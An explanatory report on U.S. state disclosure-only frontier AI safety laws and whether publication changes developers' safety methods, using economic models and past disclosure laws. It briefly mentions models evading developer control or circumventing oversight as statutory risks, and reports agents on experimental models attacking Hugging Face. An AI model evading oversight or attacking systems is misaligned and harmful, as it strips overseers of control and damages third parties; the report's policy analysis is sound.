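# Disclosure-only AI safety laws and whether transparency changes developers' methods

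## What the laws require developers to publish

Disclosure-only AI safety laws require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish or report what they do about safety, without prescribing what they must do. California passed the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, a similar law that also requires yearly outside audits.

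Whether disclosure-only laws make AI development safer depends on how developers respond. They might adopt better safety methods, meaning ways of finding or reducing risk, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, systems that monitor a model's behaviour or evaluations by outsiders. Or they might only write down what they were already doing. Their response depends partly on the legal duties, which determine what a company has to do, what it may leave out and what outsiders can see.

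### Which companies and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two tiers of company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations). The count includes later training that adapts an existing model, so a company can exceed the threshold by building on an older model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

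The statute concerns only "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Dangerous medical advice that a chatbot gives to one person is outside this definition, even if that person dies.

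### The duties under SB 53

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute. It must cover ten topics. Four concern the assessment of models: the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow when a model reaches one, the review of both before the developer deploys the model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of third parties to check the results. Five concern the organisation: how it draws on national and international standards, protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft, responds to incidents, governs all of this internally and decides when to update the framework. The last topic is the risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

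SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law sets no capability threshold, specifies no tests and requires no minimum amount of outside evaluation. On a plain reading, a developer that makes little use of third parties can comply by describing that limited use accurately.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute does not define "material", sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it. A developer can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification, and the public may not learn of the change until 30 days after it is made.

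Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card, the document describing a model's tests and safeguards that many developers already issued at release, can serve as the report. The developer also has some say over when a modified model needs a new report, since its own framework explains how it determines whether a modification is substantial enough.

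Developers do not have to publish the report for models they use only internally, because internal use does not count as deployment. Instead, a large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

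Cal OES also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which the law defines mostly as events that have already harmed someone. Frontier developers, large or small, must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries through a portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, where members of the public can also report incidents.

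These filings are confidential, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Instead, Cal OES will publish a yearly report, starting in January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Outside researchers can therefore study frameworks and system cards, but only a few officials can see the summaries about internal use, which is where developers first use their newest models.

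The law's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority to act. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whistleblowers who use it monthly updates and pass the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter.

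Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No agency checks redactions before publication.

### The penalty clause, and how far "disclosure-only" is accurate

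Under California's law, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties from a large frontier developer for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty for a breach that lasts months is hard to predict. The clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

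The fourth ground is unusual because it holds developers to promises whose content they choose. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release, and then releases a model without the test. SB 53 doesn't require that test, but skipping it after promising it is a violation that can cost up to $1 million. A competitor that promises in its framework only to consider outside testing where appropriate could skip the same test without violating the law.

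"Disclosure-only" accurately describes how SB 53 treats safety methods, but it is too narrow a label for the whole statute. The law doesn't list required tests, set a ceiling on acceptable risk, require a licence or give anyone the power to stop a release. The idea that developers should take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks appears only in the legislature's opening findings, where it creates no duty. However, a company must have a framework, follow it and tell the truth about it, and the whistleblower rules prescribe procedures. A developer that had never considered the risks of internal use must now at least decide what to write about them.

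Commentators disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides for. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) described its design as trusting companies to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), saw no systematic way to verify compliance and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

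The statutory text is closer to Americans for Responsible Innovation's reading. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, but no section authorises an agency to inspect a developer's systems, demand its test records or order an audit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. The state has begun to build some of that capacity. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI verification organisations and auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), though the ban on unregistered auditors does not start until 2029.

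### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level.

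The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeats California's ten framework topics, the 30-day justification, the transparency report and the fine for breaking one's own framework. Unlike California's law, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. This difference may matter because it gives the state a firmer basis for objecting to a vague framework.

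The larger differences between New York's law and California's are administrative. In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its identity, owners and contacts and paying a share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement does not have to cover safety. The office can also make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York's disclosure duties could grow without new legislation. California's Act gives Cal OES no comparable power.

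New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The office has opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and ten topics, and takes its whistleblower section from California and its 72-hour deadline and ownership statement from New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that, under the signed Act, developers do not have to publish a framework until 2028, when the audits also begin.

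| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
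| Ownership statement | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force until the end of 2026. Any effect on developers' methods so far comes either from SB 53's first eleven months or from companies preparing for rules they expected.

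### What developers published before the laws

Twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had already published safety frameworks when the first state law requiring them took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds.

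The voluntary pledge went further than the laws do in one respect. Its signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and mitigations but does not require it to stop development or deployment. The statute added legal force, a fixed list of topics, deadlines and a channel for reporting to the state.

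Lawmakers knew that they were codifying an existing practice. The California Legislature found that major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that either law had an effect, since the company may well have had one in 2025. The laws could have more effect on developers that had published nothing and on topics that the voluntary documents had left out.

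### A new text, a new method and the law as cause

Suppose a developer's 2025 framework didn't cover the risks of using its models in-house, and the January 2026 version has two pages on them. Anyone can see this change in the text by comparing the two versions. SB 53 very probably explains it, because the law requires frameworks to cover internal use.

The two pages don't show whether the company changed its methods, meaning that it started, stopped or altered a safety method in practice. Its engineers may have begun to record and review what the models do on company computers, they may have been doing so for a year before a lawyer wrote it up, or the pages may describe a plan that nobody has carried out. Evidence of a change has to come from sources closer to the work: test results in a system card, the account of an outside evaluator with access, testimony from staff, or an incident that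 shows what the monitoring caught and missed.

Even if the engineers did begin something new in 2026, SB 53 may not be the reason. In July of that year, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and in November California sued over it. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53. A developer that tightened its monitoring that autumn could have been responding to the attack, the lawsuit, worried customers or its duties under SB 53, and no one could tell which from the date alone. To credit the law, we need some idea of what the developer would have done without it.

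That comparison can also reveal effects that don't show up in a before-and-after view. A company under pressure to release faster might keep a slow and expensive test because it committed to the test in its framework and would have to publish a justification for dropping it. Its methods would look unchanged from one year to the next even though the law had made a difference. The law could also have the opposite effect, if a developer gave up a useful practice because putting it in writing had become a legal risk.

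## How publication could change safety methods, and how it could fail to

A disclosure-only law won't change safety methods unless publication gives developers a reason to work differently. That reason could come from reputation, scrutiny, litigation or the act of writing the disclosure.

Publication can affect a developer's reputation by letting people compare it with its rivals. If one developer's system card reports that outside experts tested a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and a rival's card reports no such test, customers, investors and job applicants can hold the difference against the rival. Even a single researcher or journalist may notice that a framework sets a threshold for cyberattack capability without naming a test for it, and say so in public. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework can face penalties under SB 53, and a plaintiff in some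 other case might cite the promise as evidence of what the company knew it should do.

Writing a safety framework can change how a company works even if nobody outside reads it. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the response to critical safety incidents. An employee who drafts that passage has to ask who may shut down a misbehaving model outside working hours, and may discover that nobody has decided. Large organisations are prone to such gaps. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which was that specialisation kept every part of the organisation from seeing all of its deviations together. Someone who has to describe the whole safety process in one document must at least look across departments. The effect is probably largest the first time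 a company writes a framework, and small for a company that has maintained one since 2023.

The experts who advised California before SB 53 emphasised transparency's effects on outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, argued that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. It paired transparency with independent ways to verify companies' claims, which SB 53 mostly lacks.

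### The action cycle

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies eighteen disclosure policies and describes how they work as an "action cycle". A law compels a company to publish information. Readers take it in and change what they do, for instance by buying from another company. The company notices and changes its practices. The change lawmakers want comes last, so a break at any earlier step prevents it.

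This makes disclosure a less certain tool than an ordinary safety standard, which specifies what a company must change. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) points out that under a disclosure law, the company gets an ambiguous signal from other people's reactions and decides for itself whether and how to respond.

Disclosure can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung, Graham and Weil, who distinguish policies that have effects from policies that are effective, give the example of nutrition labels. If shoppers read the labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy without reducing heart disease. Similarly, if business customers came to prefer developers with long system cards, developers might write longer cards without changing their tests.

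Readers use information when it helps with a decision they face, reaches them while they are deciding and makes sense to them. Fung and colleagues cite a study of the safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals, in which workers understood only about 60 per cent of the contents. Safety frameworks are also hard to read, and they offer customers less personal benefit than a food label, which helps shoppers protect their own health. Someone who chooses a chatbot from the developer less likely to contribute to a catastrophe gains almost nothing personally, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Ordinary customers are therefore unlikely to use disclosures to press developers to reduce catastrophic risk.

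Even if few customers read AI developers' safety frameworks, researchers and safety organisations could use them to press for changes in developers' methods. Mortgage disclosure has been used in this way. Since 1975 a federal law has required American banks to disclose their mortgage lending, and the data now include borrowers' race and income. Few borrowers consult the data when choosing a lender, but community groups, economists and bank regulators used them to document racial discrimination, and advocacy groups then negotiated with individual banks over their lending. Safety frameworks are harder to use because each AI developer writes its own in prose, whereas banks report figures in a common format.

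The company's half of the cycle can also fail, because managers have to notice a reaction, understand its cause and be able to respond in time. A developer that loses a contract may never learn whether its safety record was a factor. Companies also sometimes act before any reader has reacted. Fung and colleagues found that food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. If AI developers likewise changed their methods in 2025 because they expected SB 53, a comparison that starts in January 2026 will miss those changes.

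### The unravelling argument

One line of economic theory suggests that good companies will disclose voluntarily and that their disclosure will force the rest to follow. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples, that the seller has counted them and that the seller cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said so. If the seller says "at least six", they should assume exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide facts but not misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he hides is very unfavourable, so he hides nothing.

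Among AI developers, the company with the best tests would publish first to distinguish itself. The second best would follow to avoid being grouped with weaker companies, and so on, until readers took silence as a sign of poor quality. Economists call this process "unravelling". The same reasoning applies to vague statements, so a sceptical reader should take "we use outside evaluators where appropriate" to mean that the developer may use none.

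If unravelling worked perfectly, SB 53 would be unnecessary. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists the assumptions unravelling needs, including that disclosure costs nothing, that quality lies along one well-defined dimension, and that consumers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

The assumption that matters most for safety frameworks is that disclosures can be verified. Grossman contrasted the number of apples in a box, which anyone can check by opening it, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because it isn't detailed enough. A framework's promise of "rigorous evaluations" is also too vague to check. A system card that names a test and gives a score is closer to being verifiable, but outsiders without access to the model still cannot check the score. Milgrom's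 result also requires that buyers can detect when a salesman is withholding information, and outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran but did not report.

Developers themselves may not know how risky their models are. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises a result by Dye (1985) that when some sellers don't know their own quality, those with bad news can stay silent and pass as ignorant. Methods for measuring catastrophic risk are immature enough that a developer can plausibly say it has no result to report.

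SB 53 requires large frontier developers to address specified topics and penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not make vague claims any easier to check.

### A model of the decision to adopt a method

A small model combines the chance that outsiders can see a method with the chance that they act on what they see. Suppose a developer adopts a safety method if

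b + p·d·L > c

Here c is the cost of the method, including any delay to a release, and b is its benefit to the developer, such as fewer embarrassing failures. p is the chance that outsiders can tell when a developer doesn't use the method, d is the chance that someone acts on that knowledge, and L is the developer's resulting loss, for example from cancelled contracts.

In an illustrative case, b = 12, c = 20 and L = 100, all in millions of dollars, and d = 0.1. Before a disclosure law, outsiders have an even chance of telling whether the developer uses the method, so p = 0.5. The left side is 12 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 17, which is less than c, so the developer does not adopt the method. If the law raises p to 0.9, the left side rises to 21 and the developer adopts it.

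If the audience is half as likely to act (d = 0.05), the sum is only 16.5 with p at 0.9, and even perfect visibility would raise it only to 17. Publication cannot make up for an audience that does nothing. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a similar point in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* about reports held by a state agency with limited authority. In that case, they argue, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

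In the model, the law also has a limited effect even when it works. With d back at 0.1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected loss from $5 million to $9 million, so the law affects only methods whose cost exceeds their private benefit by an amount in that range. Developers were already using methods with a lower net cost, and they will still avoid those with a higher one.

California's fines barely change this calculation. If the maximum penalty of $1 million is the only loss, then L = 1 and the left side is 12 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 12.09. If detection and punishment were certain, it would be 13, still 7 short of the cost. At the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, adoption would pay only if the state imposed 89 maximum fines for the same omission. New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations would raise the left side to at most 15. A developer that never promised the method,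 and never claimed to use it, generally owes no fine for going without it. Nearly all of the pressure to adopt it would have to come from customers, courts, employees and legislators.

Writing the framework affects b. A company that wrongly believes it has a shutdown procedure sees no value in creating one, and drafting the framework corrects that mistake. No outsider has to see or do anything, so this effect remains even if p and d are close to zero.

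### Vaguer promises

The model treats p as fixed, but p largely depends on a document the developer writes. If the developer makes a precise promise, outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise, and it risks a penalty if it doesn't. A vague promise avoids both the check and the penalty, so making promises enforceable can lead developers to write vaguer ones.

This problem remains even though the fines are small, because changing the wording of a promise costs much less than changing methods. Suppose a developer has promised an outside test before every release but expects deadlines to make it skip one test in five. If every breach brought the maximum California fine of $1 million, the developer would pay an average of $200,000 per release. That would give it little reason to spend $20 million on a safety method, but enough reason to have a lawyer replace "will" with "may".

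Other pressures discourage vague or weak promises. Sceptical readers might judge a developer harshly for being vague, as the unravelling argument implies, and a business customer may insist on firm commitments. The duty to justify material changes may make a developer hesitate to weaken an existing promise, and New York's requirement for detail may keep it from writing a vague one. How much these pressures matter depends again on whether anyone reads the documents and acts on them. A developer can also avoid these pressures by keeping its ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and putting only modest promises in a separate compliance framework.

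### Fewer assessments

Disclosure duties can also discourage a company from finding things out. Dranove and Jin trace this argument to Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994), and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

For example, suppose half of all products are worth $100 and half are worth $40, and nobody can tell which is which without a test. Under voluntary disclosure, four in five sellers test. Those with good results publish them and charge $100. Those with bad results publish nothing, so buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who never tested. Buyers will pay $50 for a product with no published result, the average value of products in that mixed group. A seller who tests can expect $75 on average, compared with $50 for one who doesn't, so testing is worth $25.

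If the law makes sellers publish every test result, a product without a published result must be untested. Buyers will pay $70 for an untested product, which is the average value of all products. A seller who tests has an equal chance of getting $100 or $40, which also averages $70, so testing now costs money without raising the average price.

The example is too pessimistic for AI because it assumes that a test is useful only for impressing buyers. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can fix it before release, and b includes that value. SB 53 also penalises a large frontier developer that skips an assessment it promised in its framework. Developers have the strongest incentive to know less when they promise little in their frameworks and must report only the assessments they choose to make. California's rule on internal use comes close to this, because it covers any assessments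 that a developer makes but sets no minimum for their rigour. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a design rewards companies for skipping or weakening risk assessments, and they recommend minimum requirements.

### Decoupling

A company may also publish a detailed framework and carry on as before. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why organisations let their official structures drift away from their daily work, a separation sociologists call "decoupling". The paper is about organisations such as schools and hospitals, whose results are hard for outsiders to judge. They win support by having the departments and procedures that society expects. Close inspection would reveal how poorly those procedures fit the work, so the organisations keep their goals vague, leave the work to professionals and make inspection a formality.

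Decoupling can happen in good faith. Meyer and Rowan argue that it depends on people inside and outside the organisation sincerely trusting that the formal structure works. For example, an AI company's safety staff might believe in their framework while the engineers who run the models rarely read it.

Meyer and Rowan expected an organization's formal structure to stay closely aligned with its actual work where customers can easily evaluate the product. An AI developer's customers quickly notice if a model writes bad code, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safety method prevented. Decoupling, a gap between formal structure and actual work, is thus more likely in safety work than in the rest of the business.

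The most obvious way publication can fail to change methods is for a developer to promise a test that its staff never run. SB 53 makes this riskier, because protected whistleblowers can report the breach to the attorney general. A developer can avoid that risk by wording its framework vaguely.

### What each account predicts

These mechanisms can operate together, though each leaves different evidence. The same developer might improve one method, weaken its promise about another and ignore what its framework says about a third.

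| Mechanism | What published documents should show | What should happen to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | More specific claims, especially where rivals already make them | Improvement in methods that outsiders can compare |
| Scrutiny | Corrections soon after public criticism | Changes on the points that critics raised |
| Litigation | Fewer promises that the developer cannot keep | Closer adherence to the promises that remain |
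| Writing things down | New passages on topics the developer had never covered | New procedures around the time of first drafting, even on topics that attract no outside interest |
| Vagueness | More qualifiers and fewer firm commitments once promises become enforceable | Little or no improvement |
| Avoided assessments | Fewer or narrower risk assessments | Less testing where only completed assessments trigger a report |
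| Decoupling | Similar frameworks across companies | Large differences in practice behind the similar texts |

Several of these predictions are hard to distinguish using documents alone. Frameworks would grow more alike whether developers were copying one another's best methods or only the wording. Developers might break fewer promises because they had become more reliable or because they were promising less.

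The way developers announce policy revisions offers a sharper test of whether they decouple their published policies from their work. Zhu reasons that if they do, they should publicise changes that strengthen a commitment more than changes that weaken it. If announcement writers merely lose track of what colleagues have changed, they should omit both kinds of change equally often. In Zhu's data, weakened commitments went unannounced more often, which fits decoupling better.

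Outsiders would find it hardest to detect that a developer was avoiding assessments. Anyone can spot a test missing from a system card by comparing the card with an earlier one. But if a developer started assessing the risks of internal use less often or less thoroughly, perhaps only the officials who receive its confidential summaries could notice.

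## Evidence from mine, restaurant, hospital and pollution disclosure laws

Some older disclosure laws covered one group of companies but not a similar group, so researchers can compare how the two behaved. The strongest studies of this kind concern mines, restaurants, water suppliers and hospitals, and they may not be typical. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) describes the wider research on disclosure as mixed. One of its examples is a study in which nursing-home report cards led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was minimal.

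### Republishing public records

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law passed in 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include safety citations and injuries in their quarterly and annual reports. If a mine receives an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach, its owner must make a separate filing. Investors could already find these records on the federal mine inspectorate's website, so the law mostly made companies repeat public information in their SEC filings.

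Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners had to make the filings with mines whose owners did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of a law as

(change at covered mines) − (change at mines not covered)

Comparing the two groups cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as a general tightening of inspections. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the filings reduced citations by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study counted citations per hour of inspection, so less frequent inspections cannot explain the fall in citations. Productivity also dropped by 0.9 per cent, which suggests that the companies were devoting resources to real safety work.

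The pressure probably came from investors. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in both places.

The main weakness is the comparison group. Difference-in-differences works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the law, and publicly traded companies may run mines differently from private owners. The economists Gilje and Wittry found that safety in coal mines got much worse when publicly traded companies owned them. Mines with poor records have more room to improve, so those owned by publicly traded companies might have improved more even without the law.

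In *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, a review of research on social and environmental disclosure, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019) report that covered companies were also more likely than others to close dangerous mines. If private owners took over that production, miners as a whole gained less than the estimates imply.

The law also attached legal consequences to mine data that was already public. A legal note on Mondaq (2012) explains that companies formally "file" the data with the SEC, so executives must certify it and the company can be liable for errors. SB 53 similarly attaches legal consequences to existing documents. A developer that reissued its 2025 framework unchanged in January 2026 would have told readers nothing new, but the state could now fine it for breaking the framework. The mine study makes it plausible that adding legal consequences could change conduct.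 However, developers post their frameworks on their own websites, and investors reacted much less to mine records that appeared only on a website.

### Better scores, but perhaps not better health

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result on a card in the window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, and a restaurant that scored below 70 had to display its numerical score. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but the results had not been on display.

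The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie estimate that mandatory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent, which is less than a third of the total rise. They estimate that two changes to the county's scoring rules added about 8 points and 2 points that did not reflect cleaner kitchens.

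This estimate has no control group, because from January 1998 every restaurant received a card at its next inspection. The evidence that diners responded is better, because inspectors came at random times and Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had cards with restaurants still waiting for one. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once display was mandatory, an A grade raised revenue by 5.7 per cent, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, while a B raised it by 0.7 per cent and a C lowered it by 1 per cent.

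Some cities in the county adopted the rule late. Until then, their restaurants received cards but could choose whether to show them, and scores still rose by 3.9 per cent. This fits the unravelling argument, but Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have been preparing for a mandate they expected.

Scores could also have risen because inspectors marked more generously once a B could hurt a business, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness. They found a 20 per cent fall relative to the rest of California. Ho and colleagues found that officials and commentators cited this result in 61 per cent of the debates they identified over whether to adopt restaurant grades. They also point out that *Full Disclosure*, the book that set out the action cycle, relied only on the Los Angeles evidence when it presented restaurant grades as a model disclosure policy.

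Ho and colleagues reproduced the result, then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. The longer record showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to other southern Californian counties, none of which had changed their grading, and found almost the same "effect". Jin and Leslie had also assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the rest of California. The effect disappeared when Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours.

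Replying in the same journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant.

The health benefit is therefore neither proven nor disproved. A small number of outbreaks cause most of the admissions, and in an earlier version of their paper Ho and colleagues reported that improved research designs lacked the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the scores or the revenue figures, so their work does not weaken the evidence that diners and restaurants responded. Measuring whether an AI law prevents catastrophes will be much harder, because food poisoning sends people to hospital every month, while an AI catastrophe may happen only once or never.

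### Customers who cannot switch

Drinking water is a useful test of whether the effect of disclosure depends on customers having a choice, because few households can change their water supplier the way diners can avoid a restaurant with a poor grade.

The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act required American water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminant levels and violations of water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the requirement led larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to customers, to cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent.

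Large suppliers differ from small ones in many ways besides how they deliver a report, and the study covered only one state. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) used national data for 1990 to 2001 and matched similar suppliers before comparing them. It again found a significant reduction, this time in violations that affect health. The main remaining weakness is the quality of the violation records, which regulators and researchers have criticised. Suppliers also do much of the testing themselves, so a supplier could improve its report by sampling its water less carefully instead of treating it better.

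It is also unclear why the suppliers responded. Customers could complain to managers or local politicians, and managers may have disliked telling every household about a violation. Either explanation would be mildly encouraging for AI laws, because members of the public can complain and vote even where they have little power as customers. But people drink the water themselves, so they have a personal reason to read the report.

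Bad publicity about one company can also influence others. Christensen, Hail and Leuz describe a study by Johnson (2020) of a US agency that announced workplace-safety violations in press releases. Where local newspapers received the releases, other employers nearby complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. California's yearly report on AI incidents is unlikely to have this effect, because the state will anonymise the information.

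### Improving the record instead of the work

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how patients fared after heart bypass surgery. A hospital can improve its results by operating better or by avoiding patients who are likely to do badly. Adjusting the results for how ill patients are reduces the incentive to turn them away, but a surgeon who examines a patient may see risks that the adjustment doesn't include.

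Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, to estimate the report cards' effects. According to a summary of the published article, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. One benefit, described in NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was a rise in the share of sicker heart patients treated at teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases. Overall, Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards increased the use of medical resources and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients. This conclusion covers only the short run, so surgeons may have later improved enough to outweigh the harm.

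*Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*, a later study of Pennsylvania surgeons by Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, found that poorly rated and unrated surgeons lost patients, while highly rated surgeons saw no change.

The report cards alone could not have revealed the harm, because they left out the patients whom surgeons declined to operate on. Dranove and colleagues detected it using Medicare records, which covered patients whether or not they had the operation. AI developers can also leave risks out of their public reports. For instance, they can keep a model with an unfavorable test result for internal use, for which SB 53 requires no transparency report.

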